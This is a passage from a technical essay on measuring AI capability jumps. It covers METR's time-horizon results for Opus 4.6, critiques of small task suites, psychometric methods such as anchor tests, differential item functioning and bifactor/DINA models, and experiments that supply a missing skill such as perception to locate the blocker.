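| Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a language model with scrambled embeddings (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% |
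| Symbolic regression, level 2 (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |
| A research question called "which does worse" (HCAST) | 0% | 0% |

METR attributes the difference almost entirely to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that it rates at eight hours each. The suite contains five of them. Opus 4.5 always solved one and averaged 25% on the other four. Its overall average of 40% is roughly what a horizon of about five hours implies for eight-hour tasks, so leaving out RE-Bench changed its horizon little. Opus 4.6 averaged 97% on the same four, although its fitted curve implies only a little over 50% at that length. Because the suite has so few tasks this long, these successes shifted the whole curve towards longer tasks.

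One explanation is that the gained tasks draw on the same skill, optimisation. Each RE-Bench task asks for the best possible score on some measure, such as a program's running time, a language model's prediction error or the share of contest problems solved. METR notes that Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other optimisation tasks, which Anthropic ran and reported in its release documentation. Kwa and colleagues had sorted the RE-Bench tasks by what they optimise almost a year before Opus 4.6 came out, so nobody invented the label to explain the jump.

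But the tasks also all involve machine learning, and METR sets the pass mark for each in the same way, as the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An AI model that had been scoring just below several of these pass marks could start passing after a small improvement. Comparing the raw scores would show whether this had happened.

The symbolic regression task requires finding a formula that fits some data, so it could count as optimisation. But classifying it that way after seeing that Opus 4.6 had gained it would make the pattern look stronger than it is.

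Another explanation is that the tasks were in Opus 4.6's training data. Anthropic denied training on them and METR found no sign of memorisation, but the task results can't settle the matter because all five RE-Bench tasks are public, so excluding public tasks excludes all of them. If publication were the cause, Opus 4.6 should also have improved on other public tasks, but only two had room for improvement, and it gained one and failed the other. Testing on new, unpublished optimisation tasks would distinguish the two explanations.

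METR suspects that the result mainly reflects noise from having few tasks. Luck in the choice of tasks is a much more plausible cause than luck on individual attempts, which is unlikely. If both AI models had the same chance of success on the chatbot task, the probability of six failures by one and six successes by the other would be at most 1 in 4,096. But METR could easily have included two eight-hour optimisation tasks in its suite, or ten, and Opus 4.6 would then have had a different horizon.

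Together with a shared strength, this is probably the best explanation. Opus 4.6 seems to have become much better at optimisation tasks, and the suite happened to have several of them at a length where they counted heavily. Opus 4.5 already solved one of these tasks every time and three others occasionally, so optimisation was not strictly a shared blocker. The private-only horizon is also very uncertain, so the lower figure does not prove that general progress was exactly on trend.

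### The critique of the 14 tasks

Critics were saying that METR's results depend on very few tasks before Opus 4.6 came out. In December 2025, *how to game the metr plot* pointed out that the best AI models' time horizons had been between one and four hours that year, and that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning work. Short descriptions of METR's tasks were public, so a developer could train an AI model on similar ones and raise its time horizon, perhaps without meaning to. The post argued that investors and safety researchers were drawing large conclusions from this small sample.

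The post's best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours but on none of its attempts at tasks of two to four hours. METR's curve put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The longer range had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic had avoided training its models in hacking for safety reasons. If so, the low horizon partly reflected one missing skill, and a model that gained it would have appeared to make a sudden advance in the length of task it could handle. However, the post offers no direct evidence about the training, and six tasks are too few to rule out other causes.

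The post also estimated horizons from each AI model's overall accuracy, ignoring which tasks it had solved, and still got a steady exponential trend. It took this as a sign that METR's assumed curve was producing the trend almost automatically. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves give an exponential trend too. The employee thought the trend arises because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of their length and AI models' raw scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. Another reader had estimated the horizons without assuming a particular curve and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The post's author then accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter.

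But the accuracy exercise does show that you can tell little from a time horizon about which tasks an AI model gained. A comment on the post gives overall scores of about 75% for Opus 4.5 and 70% for GPT-5. On METR's figures at the time, Opus 4.5's horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's. If all 170 tasks had counted equally, the five-point gap in scores would have been only eight or nine tasks, so a fairly small cluster could have produced it.

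METR's staff largely conceded the point about the number of tasks. A researcher who co-wrote the original paper replied that the "limited number and distribution of tasks" was near the top of the list of reasons people overrate time horizons. In a longer note in January 2026, METR acknowledged that the data are too thin for some analyses of subsets of tasks. This limits how much the leave-one-out check can show on this suite.

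The mix of tasks can change horizon estimates substantially. For the enlarged suite it released later that month, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR also changed its testing software, but attributes most of the differences to the tasks and to random variation between runs. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for recent AI models.

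The critique is therefore much stronger against a single jump than against the long-run trend, which depends on different tasks at each stage. But the tasks are not very varied. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that nearly all the horizons on METR's chart fall in the range that HCAST covers. If HCAST as a whole favours the kinds of work that developers train for, leaving out one task family at a time will not reveal that bias.

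### When the tasks are secret

To check a jump this way, an outsider needs to know what the tasks require. Kwa and colleagues do not share the content of most tasks because AI models might be trained on them, deliberately or by accident. Outsiders can still use METR's per-task results to leave out one family at a time, but they have to guess the skills from names and short descriptions, which may not mention the step where an AI model fails. For example, a task described as fixing a bug might also require reading a chart.

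Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing the skill labels with the results while keeping the tasks secret. They can also finalize the labels before the next AI model arrives and let a few outside experts inspect a random sample of tasks. If nobody has recorded the relevant skill, evaluators can use a statistical model to look for groups of tasks whose results are correlated.

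## Testing for a shared skill with statistical models

An AI model that improves in general will also solve more tasks inside a suspected cluster. To predict how many, an evaluator can use an anchor test, which estimates the model's ability using only tasks outside the cluster (the anchor tasks) and uses that estimate to predict its score inside. If the actual score is far above the prediction, general ability doesn't explain the gain.

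### The anchor test

On the 100-task benchmark, the 60 ordinary tasks can serve as anchors for the 40 that need S. The evaluator first estimates the difficulty of every task from the results of earlier AI models. The evaluator then holds those difficulties fixed and finds the ability that makes the new AI model's results on the anchors most likely. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the same step to place new language models on an existing scale.

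Suppose the ordinary tasks have a difficulty of 0 and the cluster tasks a difficulty of 2.94. An AI model with an ability of 0, like the old one, would then solve half of the ordinary tasks and 5% of the cluster tasks.

| New AI model | Anchors solved (of 60) | Estimated ability | Predicted cluster score (of 40) | Actual cluster score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With skill S | 30 | 0 | 2 | 18 | +16 |
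| Better in general | 45 | 1.10 | 5.5 | 3 | −2.5 |
| Some of both | 36 | 0.41 | 2.9 | 12 | +9.1 |

The AI model that learned S is no better than the old one on the anchors, so the item-response formula predicts that it will solve 2 tasks in the cluster, but it solves 18. The AI model that improved in general does slightly worse on the cluster than predicted, because the formula assumes that general ability helps as much there as on other tasks, when it helps much less without S.

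Estimating ability from all 100 tasks would spoil the test. The AI model with skill S solves 48 in total, which gives an estimated ability of about 0.95. A model with that ability would be expected to solve 43 ordinary tasks and 5 in the cluster. The model with S would seem to have improved at everything but done unexpectedly badly on the ordinary tasks. The same error occurs on a smaller scale if a few anchors need S and the evaluator doesn't know it.

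With only 60 anchors, the ability estimate has a margin of error of about 0.5. The prediction could therefore range from about 1 to 3 tasks, which is still far below 18.

### How unusual the excess is

If the 40 results were independent and each had a 5% chance of success, an AI model would solve 18 or more of the tasks about once in seven trillion tries. That figure greatly overstates the certainty because all of them depend on S.

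Suppose one in ten AI models of this general ability has learned S and solves half the cluster on average, while the other nine solve none of it. The average across all the models is still 2 tasks out of 40, but about 8% of them would now solve at least 18.

The evaluator can still be confident that this AI model does much better on the cluster than on the anchors, but can't be sure how unusual such a gap is. About two times in three, none of four earlier AI models would have the skill, so an evaluator could easily mistake an ordinary difference between AI models for a new development. Running the anchor test on every earlier AI model shows how large the gaps normally are.

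### Differential item functioning

Examiners have a similar problem when a question favours one group of pupils. A mathematics question about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for equally able pupils who have. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) gives the usual definition of differential item functioning (DIF): people of equal ability, but from different groups, have systematically different chances of answering a question correctly. One common test fits the equation

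log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G

where p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is ability, and G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If β₂ is not zero, the question is easier for one group at the same ability.

In the anchor test, the two groups are the earlier AI models and the new one. For the AI model that learned S, β₂ is about 2.7 on the cluster tasks and zero on the ordinary ones. Because the new model is the only member of its group, the results on any single task are too noisy to be very informative. The evaluator therefore adds up the excess over a whole cluster, which should have been labelled in advance.

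DIF is very common among AI models, so finding it on a few tasks is weak evidence of a missing skill. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) looked for DIF between families of open-weights AI models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They used the Mantel–Haenszel test, sorting the AI models into ten bands of ability and comparing families within each band. With the Llama family as the baseline, 30% of the questions had moderate or large DIF for the Yi family, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar.

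Translation has a similar effect. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares AI models' answers in English with those in other languages. On average, 32% of the MMLU questions tested and 48% of the problems in MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, had significant DIF. For those questions, the chance of a correct answer typically changed by about 38 percentage points.

Because anchors can have DIF too, Paquin and Jain repeated their test using as anchors only the 4,714 questions with negligible DIF in every comparison. In the first test, questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) were about seven percentage points more likely to show DIF than the others, and the second test reproduced that difference.

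Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 questions from American school tests and concluded that many of the words associated with DIF reflect minor topics that the test designers included on purpose. Examiners usually treat DIF as a possible fault in a question, but an evaluator looking for a shared blocker wants to find DIF of this kind. If the affected tasks all need one skill, gaining that skill is a plausible explanation for the jump, whereas unrelated tasks suggest ordinary differences between AI models.

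### Three statistical models of skill

The item-response model with one ability cannot represent an AI model that is strong in one area and weak in another. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the item-response model gives the AI model with the higher ability a better chance of success on every task. Three kinds of statistical model relax this assumption.

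A multidimensional item-response model gives each AI model several abilities. As *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) explains, a list of numbers takes the place of the single θ:

success = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − b)

Each a sets how much the task draws on that ability, and b sets the difficulty. Software can estimate all the a's from the results, but then someone has to work out what the abilities mean. Alternatively, the evaluator can decide beforehand which tasks draw on which ability. This gives a hypothesis that the results can contradict.

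This formula adds the abilities together, so a high level of one can make up for a low level of another. If a₁ and a₂ are both 1 and b is 3, an AI model with both abilities at 0 succeeds about 5% of the time. Raising either ability to 3 increases that to 50%.

A bifactor model is a special case with one general factor, which affects every task, and several group factors, each of which affects one group of tasks:

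success = σ(a₀θ₀ + aₖθₖ − b)

Here θ₀ is general ability and θₖ is the additional ability for group k. The group factors are uncorrelated with general ability and with each other, so they capture only what general ability doesn't explain. On the 100-task benchmark, learning S leaves θ₀ unchanged and raises the group term for the cluster by about 2.7, which is the same quantity as the DIF in the anchor test.

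The DINA model, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", treats skills as all or nothing. *From Scores to Skills* (2025), which evaluates financial language models, explains the two ingredients of such models. A list records whether the AI model has each skill (α = 1) or lacks it (α = 0), and a table called the Q-matrix records whether each task requires it (q = 1 or 0). For K skills, the DINA model is

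η = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × … × α_K^q_K

success = (1 − slip)^η × guess^(1 − η)

In the first line, η is 1 if the AI model has every required skill and 0 if it lacks even one. The slip rate is the chance of failing despite having all the skills, and the guess rate is the chance of succeeding with at least one missing. With a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 5%, an AI model succeeds 90% of the time if it has every required skill and 5% of the time otherwise. The formula g × s for the cluster tasks is a graded version of the same idea.

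*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies DINA to language-model benchmarks. Experts have usually filled in the Q-matrix by hand, and *Curriculum Brain* (2026) describes that work, rather than the statistics, as the real barrier to using models like DINA at scale.

The three statistical models differ most in what they predict for an AI model that has high general ability but lacks S. Suppose its general ability is 4, enough to solve 98% of the ordinary tasks. If its group factor is the same as the old AI model's, the bifactor model predicts that it will solve 74% of the cluster. The g × s formula predicts 10%, and DINA predicts 5%. AI models that do very well elsewhere but fail easy tasks in the cluster are therefore the best evidence of a true blocker. A bifactor model can fit them only by lowering the group factor as general ability rises,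 even though these AI models lacked S all along.

Some tasks that involve two skills don't require both. *SkillEval* (2026) describes an instruction-following task that involves a word count and dialogue in Urdu. AI models with neither skill succeeded 12% of the time, those with only the Urdu skill 42%, and those with only the word-count skill 97%. DINA would wrongly predict that having just one skill is no better than having neither. In a related statistical model called DINO, any one of the listed skills is enough.

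### The statistical trace of a shared blocker

Item-response models normally assume local independence: once you know an AI model's abilities, its result on one task doesn't help predict its result on another. Local dependence is any correlation between task results that remains after the statistical model accounts for ability. If the statistical model includes only one ability, a shared blocker will produce local dependence among the cluster of tasks it affects.

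For example, suppose half of the AI models at a certain general ability have S. They solve each cluster task 45% of the time, and the others solve it 5% of the time, so the average is 25%. If the results were independent, an AI model would solve both tasks in any pair 6% of the time. Instead, it solves both 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.21. Adding a factor for S to the statistical model would remove this correlation.

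Testers measure local dependence with a statistic called Yen's Q3. They subtract the predicted success rate from each actual result, then correlate the differences for each pair of tasks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that Q3 averages close to zero on several benchmarks. On ARC, a set of science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, only about 1% of pairs were above 0.20. The paper concludes that local independence holds reasonably well and attributes the exceptions to shared templates or topics.

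However, 1% of pairs can include a sizeable cluster of tasks. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, a cluster of ten accounts for only 45 of the 4,950 pairs, or 0.9%. An evaluator should check whether the correlated pairs are scattered across the benchmark or concentrated among the same few tasks.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested for general and group factors using 4,287 AI models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models. The models had attempted about 20,700 tasks from six benchmarks, which covered knowledge, science, mathematics, two kinds of reasoning and following instructions. Fitting a statistical model to every task at once would have taken too much computation, so the researchers drew a small random sample of tasks from each benchmark, fitted six different structures to the sampled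 tasks, and repeated this 400 times.

| Structure | Assumption | Misfit to correlations | Prediction of held-out results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| General factor | One ability for everything | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | General ability works through benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Separate benchmark abilities that may be related | 0.05 | 0.73 |
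| Bifactor | General ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | General ability plus benchmark abilities that may be related | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The misfit column shows how poorly each structure reproduces the correlations between tasks, so lower is better. The last column shows how often the structure predicts a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

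Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor model. The correlated bifactor model reproduced the correlations slightly better but was much worse at predicting results left out of the fitting, which suggests it was fitting noise. The model with independent factors predicted as well as the bifactor model, but it fit the correlations worst because it leaves out any relation between benchmarks. The case for a general factor therefore comes from the correlations rather than from better predictions.

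The bifactor model was the best compromise among the six, but it did not fit especially well. Its median comparative fit index, a standard measure of fit, was 0.80, while testers usually look for at least 0.95. When the researchers randomly shuffled tasks between benchmarks, the index fell by only about 0.05, so much of the model's advantage came from its flexibility. Benchmarks are evidently poor guides to which tasks belong together, so a shared blocker won't necessarily affect exactly one benchmark.

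Local dependence remained under all six structures. The researchers tested, for each pair of tasks, whether the fit would improve if the statistical model allowed an extra correlation between them. They also showed how a hidden trait creates such correlations. If the trait affects two tasks with strengths b₁ and b₂, it adds

extra covariance = b₁ × b₂ × variance of the trait

Either a shared blocker or a habit such as ignoring the required answer format would have this effect, so the test shows that something links the tasks but not what it is.

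Some of the leftover correlations were negative. For example, all six structures tended to overestimate the correlation between success on IFEval, which tests whether AI models follow instructions, and success on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports a negative correlation between these two benchmarks after allowing for one general factor. Hardy and colleagues suspect that training AI models to follow instructions may slightly harm the kind of reasoning MuSR requires.

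They also found that rankings at the very top of the leaderboard depend heavily on things other than general ability. When they re-ranked the AI models by the general factor alone, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%. So, at least on this leaderboard, an exceptionally high total score is a poor sign of exceptional general ability.

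### Eight factors from 44 benchmarks

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, let the computer find the groups. They ran 60 AI models on 44 existing benchmarks and applied factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that explain why scores rise and fall together. (Epoch AI has used a related method, principal-component analysis, on benchmark scores.) If R is the table of correlations between benchmarks, factor analysis looks for

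R ≈ ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Λ records how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor and Ψ is the variation unique to each benchmark.

Eight factors explained most of the shared variation. The researchers used language models to give them names such as "long-document comprehension" and "precision and fidelity". The precision factor links a mathematics benchmark to one that scores summaries, perhaps because both require exact answers. Factor analysis can therefore suggest a shared skill that sorting tasks by subject would miss, although the factor's name is only an interpretation.

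All eight factors reappeared when the researchers left out 30% of the AI models at random, and dropping any one benchmark barely changed them. But when the researchers estimated the factors from 48 earlier AI models and used them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones, the average error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42.

Maimon and colleagues take this to mean that newer AI models mostly moved along the existing factors rather than adding new ones. The larger error doesn't establish that, because the old factors would also have reconstructed the newer models' scores poorly if those models had learned a skill that all the older ones lacked. A rise in this error is a reason to look for a new skill, but changes in architecture or training can cause it too.

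### A second ability in MMLU

Paquin and Jain mainly asked whether MMLU's single score combines different abilities. They used answers from 1,000 open-weights AI models to all 14,042 questions, and divided the questions into STEM and other subjects using the classification by MMLU's designers. They then compared a statistical model in which answers depend on one ability with a model in which they depend on two.

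The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, which is very high but clearly below 1. To check whether the second ability was real, the researchers hid 5% of the answers, about 700,000, and predicted them with both statistical models. The two-ability model did better, by a margin far too large to be chance. But the improvement was tiny in practice, raising the probability given to each actual result by about 0.03% in relative terms.

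A nearly perfect correlation can still hide large exceptions. Paquin and Jain put both abilities on the same scale and calculated the gap between them for each AI model. The gaps had a standard deviation of 0.19, but Qwen2-72B, which they describe as tuned for reasoning, was 0.88 better at STEM than its other results implied, a gap of more than four standard deviations. An evaluator who saw only the correlation would conclude that one ability was enough and miss an AI model with an unusual strength. The anchor test is therefore more useful than a population-wide summary for judging a single new release.

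The audit also shows how much treating related tasks as independent can exaggerate certainty. The researchers compared how nine features of the wording affected difficulty in STEM and other subjects. When they treated all 14,042 questions as independent, the effects of five features differed significantly between the two groups. But questions within a subject share topics, sources and formats, and allowing for this increased the typical standard error by 65%. Under the strictest test, only the difference for the number of named entities in a question remained significant.

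### Few AI models and many near-copies

These methods work best with hundreds of AI models, but an evaluator studying frontier progress has far fewer. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's results covered 26. With 26 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.2, which is about as large as the correlation of 0.21 that S produced in the example. With 1,000 independent models, the standard error would be about 0.03.

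Public leaderboards have thousands of entries, but many are near-copies. People take an existing AI model, train it a little more, merge it with another or compress it, and submit the result as a new entry. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 AI models included 869 distinct versions, which came from only 50 combinations of family and size. If each combination counts as one observation, the standard error rises to about 0.14. Near-copies also share strengths and weaknesses, so the quirks of one popular family can look like a general pattern.

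Leaderboard results may also generalize poorly to frontier AI models. Paquin and Jain tested no closed frontier models, and the models in their sample ranged from about 3 million to over 180 billion parameters. When AI models differ this much in size, the larger ones tend to do better on everything, which by itself produces a strong general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the abilities researchers extract this way often just reflect size. A general factor from such a sample is therefore weak evidence of whether AI models of similar size improve together on unrelated tasks.

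The number of factors also varies between studies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one general factor in the scores of 156 AI models on ten benchmarks, whereas Maimon and colleagues found eight factors. The two studies used different AI models, tasks and methods, so neither number is a count of the skills AI models really have.

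### Factors that reflect developers' choices

A factor may reflect what developers trained their AI models to do. In Hardy and colleagues' data, the account that submitted a model and related submission details explained about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture. Scores on the instruction-following factor hardly depended on model size, but were much higher for models trained to follow instructions.

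A developer's training choices can make benchmark scores cluster even when the benchmarks have no skill in common. Suppose one developer trains its AI models heavily on spreadsheets and chemistry, while its competitors do neither. Scores on the two subjects will be correlated even after the statistical model accounts for general ability, and factor analysis may combine them into one factor. If there are enough AI models from each developer, checking whether the correlation also holds among them can reveal this problem.

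A statistical model can also make two unrelated skills look like one. If every developer adds chart reading and web browsing in the same release, no statistical model can distinguish the two skills using those results.

### Skills that no earlier AI model had

Local dependence appears only when some AI models have the skill and others don't, so it can't reveal a skill that all earlier AI models lacked. In the example, half of the AI models had S, and the correlation between cluster tasks was 0.21. If only one in a hundred had it, the correlation would be about 0.03, too small to notice even with 1,000 independent AI models. If none had it, the correlation would be zero.

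Before the jump, such a cluster looks like a set of hard tasks. Researchers may even discard the tasks. Hardy and colleagues, for example, excluded from their main statistical models any task on which every AI model had the same result. After the jump, the only AI model with the skill is the one whose jump the evaluator wants to explain, and a single case is not enough to estimate a new factor.

The anchor test does better here because it defines its cluster by labels rather than by correlations in the results. But it also requires an estimate of how difficult the cluster tasks are. If every earlier AI model failed all of them, the evaluator can't get this estimate from the results and has to use human completion times instead.

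Later releases can supply the missing variation. Once several developers have AI models of similar general ability, some with the skill and some without it, the cluster should show up in the correlations, but this may take months.

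## Confirming the blocker by reading failures and supplying the missing skill

An evaluator can test a suspected blocker on the old AI model without waiting for later releases. A cluster in the scores only suggests a cause. The new AI model may have solved the 40 cluster tasks because it gained skill S, or because it gained something else that those tasks also need.

The evaluator can investigate the cause more directly by reading the old model's failed attempts to see where each one went wrong, or by giving the old model the missing skill to see whether it then solves the tasks.

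### Reading the failed attempts

Each attempt leaves a record of the AI model's reasoning, actions and answer. Whoever reads the record looks for the earliest error that made the attempt fail, since later errors often follow from it. For example, a model that misreads a chart may then do correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers. An earlier error that the model notices and corrects doesn't count.

If the tasks share a blocker, most failures in the cluster will begin at the same kind of step, whereas the first errors will be scattered if the tasks are simply hard. Reading the failures can also reveal simpler causes, such as an old model that ran out of tokens or a grader that rejected a correct answer.

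*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed attempts at visual reasoning tasks, made by 24 AI models, into eleven causes. Perception accounted for 53% of the failures, inferring things that the image only implies for 41%, and abstract reasoning for 5%. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. But that reason differed between kinds of task, which looks more like several small blockers than one big one. Misjudging size and fit explained 62% of failures on questions about what an object can be used for, and misjudging which way something faces explained 42% of failures at extrapolation.

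Blaming the earliest error also exaggerates the importance of early steps. Suppose an AI model misperceives 80% of puzzles and, independently, would reason wrongly about half of them. It fails 90% of the puzzles, and a reader who blames the earliest error attributes 89% of those failures (80 of every 90) to perception. With perfect perception, the model would still fail half the puzzles. Reading failures shows which missing skill stops the old model first, but supplying that skill is a better way to estimate how much the score would rise.

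### Supplying the missing skill

Suppose S in the 100-task benchmark is reading numbers off a chart. The evaluator gives each AI model a correct table of the numbers in every chart, which raises s to 1. The expected score on the cluster is then 40g.

| AI model | g | s | Cluster tasks solved without tables (of 40) | Cluster tasks solved with tables (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
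| New, with skill S | 0.5 | 0.9 | 18 | 20 |
| New, better in general | 0.75 | 0.1 | 3 | 30 |
| New, some of both | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12 | 24 |

With the tables, the old model solves 20 tasks instead of 2, slightly more than the 18 that the new model, which has S, solves without them. Lacking S is therefore enough to explain the old model's failures. If it had been failing for some other reason, it would still have solved only about 2 tasks with the tables.

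The new model should get the tables too. If it has only improved in general, the tables raise its score by 27 tasks, which shows that it still can't read charts. Dividing the unaided score by the aided one also gives s directly. For the model with some of both, s is 12/24, or 0.5. This calculation doesn't use the ordinary tasks, so it still works when the models have reached the ceiling on those.

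The evaluator can also make the suspected part harder for the new model. If blurring the charts lowers s from 0.9 to 0.1, the model with skill S should solve 2 cluster tasks instead of 18 and do as well as before on the ordinary tasks. People should still be able to read the blurred charts, or the test shows only that the tasks have become impossible.

Both versions need a control run without the change, because an AI model with a 20% chance of solving a task will solve it on one retry in five even if the help is useless.

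### Perception and reasoning in visual puzzles

ARC puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask the solver to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Many researchers treat them as a test of reasoning. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that AI models were mainly failing to see the grids properly. They used three sets of similar puzzles:

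- Mini-ARC, which has smaller grids and simpler rules
- Bongard-LOGO, in which the solver decides whether a new drawing fits a concept
- ACRE, in which the solver works out which objects make a board light up

In the ordinary condition, the AI model got the whole puzzle as images. In the two-stage condition, it first described each image in words without seeing the others, then solved the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions. Describing each image separately kept the model from including the rule in its descriptions.

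OpenAI's GPT-4o improved from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, improved from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored 93% by itself, so its descriptions closed about 85% of the original gap between the two models. Someone who saw only the 22% and 93% scores could easily have concluded that GPT-4o was much better at reasoning.

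Wang and colleagues also read samples of the attempts and recorded the first error in each.

| Puzzles and help | Attempts read | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, images only | 50 | 39 | 5 | 6 |
| Mini-ARC, own descriptions | 50 | 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, images only | 100 | 32 | 6 | 62 |
| Bongard-LOGO, own descriptions | 100 | 13 | 14 | 73 |
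| ACRE, images only | 50 | 32 | 6 | 12 |
| ACRE, own descriptions | 50 | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions | 50 | 0 | 9 | 41 |

On Mini-ARC, GPT-4o made no perception errors in 11 of the image-only attempts and solved 6 of those. With descriptions, it made no perception errors in 26 attempts and solved 13 of those. In both conditions, it solved about half of the puzzles it perceived correctly, so nearly all of the gain came from perceiving more puzzles correctly. In terms of the 100-task benchmark, s rose and g stayed the same.

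Wang and colleagues attribute the whole improvement in the two-stage test to perception, but writing descriptions also gives the AI model more text to work with before it answers. *MM-OPD* (2026) describes another possibility. AI models sometimes perceive the relevant details but reason from the wrong ones, and a description in words or code helps them choose better evidence. A description can therefore help a model that had already perceived the image correctly.

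Both AI models are also several generations old. Poor visual perception can explain failures only when the model has to interpret an image, and researchers often supply ARC-AGI grids as text. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that turning the grids into images lowered scores because models confused cells with their neighbours.

Newer AI models still had trouble with grids in early 2026. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) tested Claude Opus, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking on transcribing fifteen 15 × 15 grids. Each grid was shown as two images, one with text symbols marking the cells and one with plain filled squares.

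Levental scored the transcriptions by F1, which falls when a model misses filled cells or reports ones that aren't there. Claude and ChatGPT scored about 84% with symbols, and Gemini scored 63%. With squares, all three scored between 29% and 39%. Printing text labels inside the squares raised Claude and Gemini to at least 80%, but ChatGPT only to 51%, so the same obstacle may affect models differently. The experiment tested only transcription, so it doesn't show how many puzzles models would get wrong because of these errors.

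### Help that gives away too much

A person who supplies the missing skill can also do part of the task that the evaluator meant to leave to the AI model. For example, someone who transcribes a chart for a particular question may copy only the two numbers that matter, so the model no longer has to choose them.

*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) limits this by having stronger AI models describe each image without seeing the question. If a model that had failed a question succeeds with such a description, the researchers count perception as a cause. They also test the reverse, having the model that failed write the description and a stronger model try to answer from it. Success there points to reasoning if the stronger model can also answer from the original image. The researchers use two stronger models and count a success with either one, which catches more causes but also makes a lucky success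 more likely.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) shows how hard it is to supply a missing skill without also solving part of the task. It tests ways of describing the screen in ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games. Listing the raw grid as text earned 3 out of 28 points for perception, while a short briefing with a picture and a few geometric facts earned 25. The paper concludes that AI models run out of moves mainly because they misperceive the games, rather than because they plan badly. But the software that prepared the facts could also detect that an icon matched the goal symbol after a quarter turn and a change of size, which is arguably part of solving the puzzle. The 28 points also measure how well the model understood the scene, not whether it won the game.

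The ordinary tasks are a way to check whether the help supplied only S. The old AI model solves half of the ordinary tasks in the 100-task benchmark, so with perfect help on S it should solve about half of the 40-task cluster too. If it solves 35, the help probably covered more than S.

### A second blocker behind the first

Supplying a missing skill can also barely raise the score if the tasks need another skill that the model lacks. Suppose the 40 cluster tasks need a second skill, T, as well as S, and the old AI model applies each skill correctly only 10% of the time. Without help, it solves 40 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 tasks on average. Supplying either S or T alone raises this to 2, and supplying both raises it to 20. An evaluator who supplied only S would wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered.

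The solution is to test the model with no help, with each kind of help alone, and with both together. *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (2026) does this with puzzles in which pictures assign made-up code words to colours and shapes, and the AI model has to name two characters using the codes. One kind of help writes out the codes and the rule for combining them. The other describes the two characters. The paper identifies the information about the characters as the bottleneck. But describing the characters replaces several steps at once, including finding the right character and recognising its colour and shape, so the test can't show which of these steps the model can't do.

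In *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), people cropped each image so that the relevant part was clearly visible, but the AI model still answered only 68% of the questions correctly. Similarly, in the Mini-ARC attempts, reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13 as perception errors fell. This happened because GPT-4o now got far enough to make reasoning errors on puzzles it had previously misperceived, not because its reasoning had become worse.

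### Humanity's First Exam

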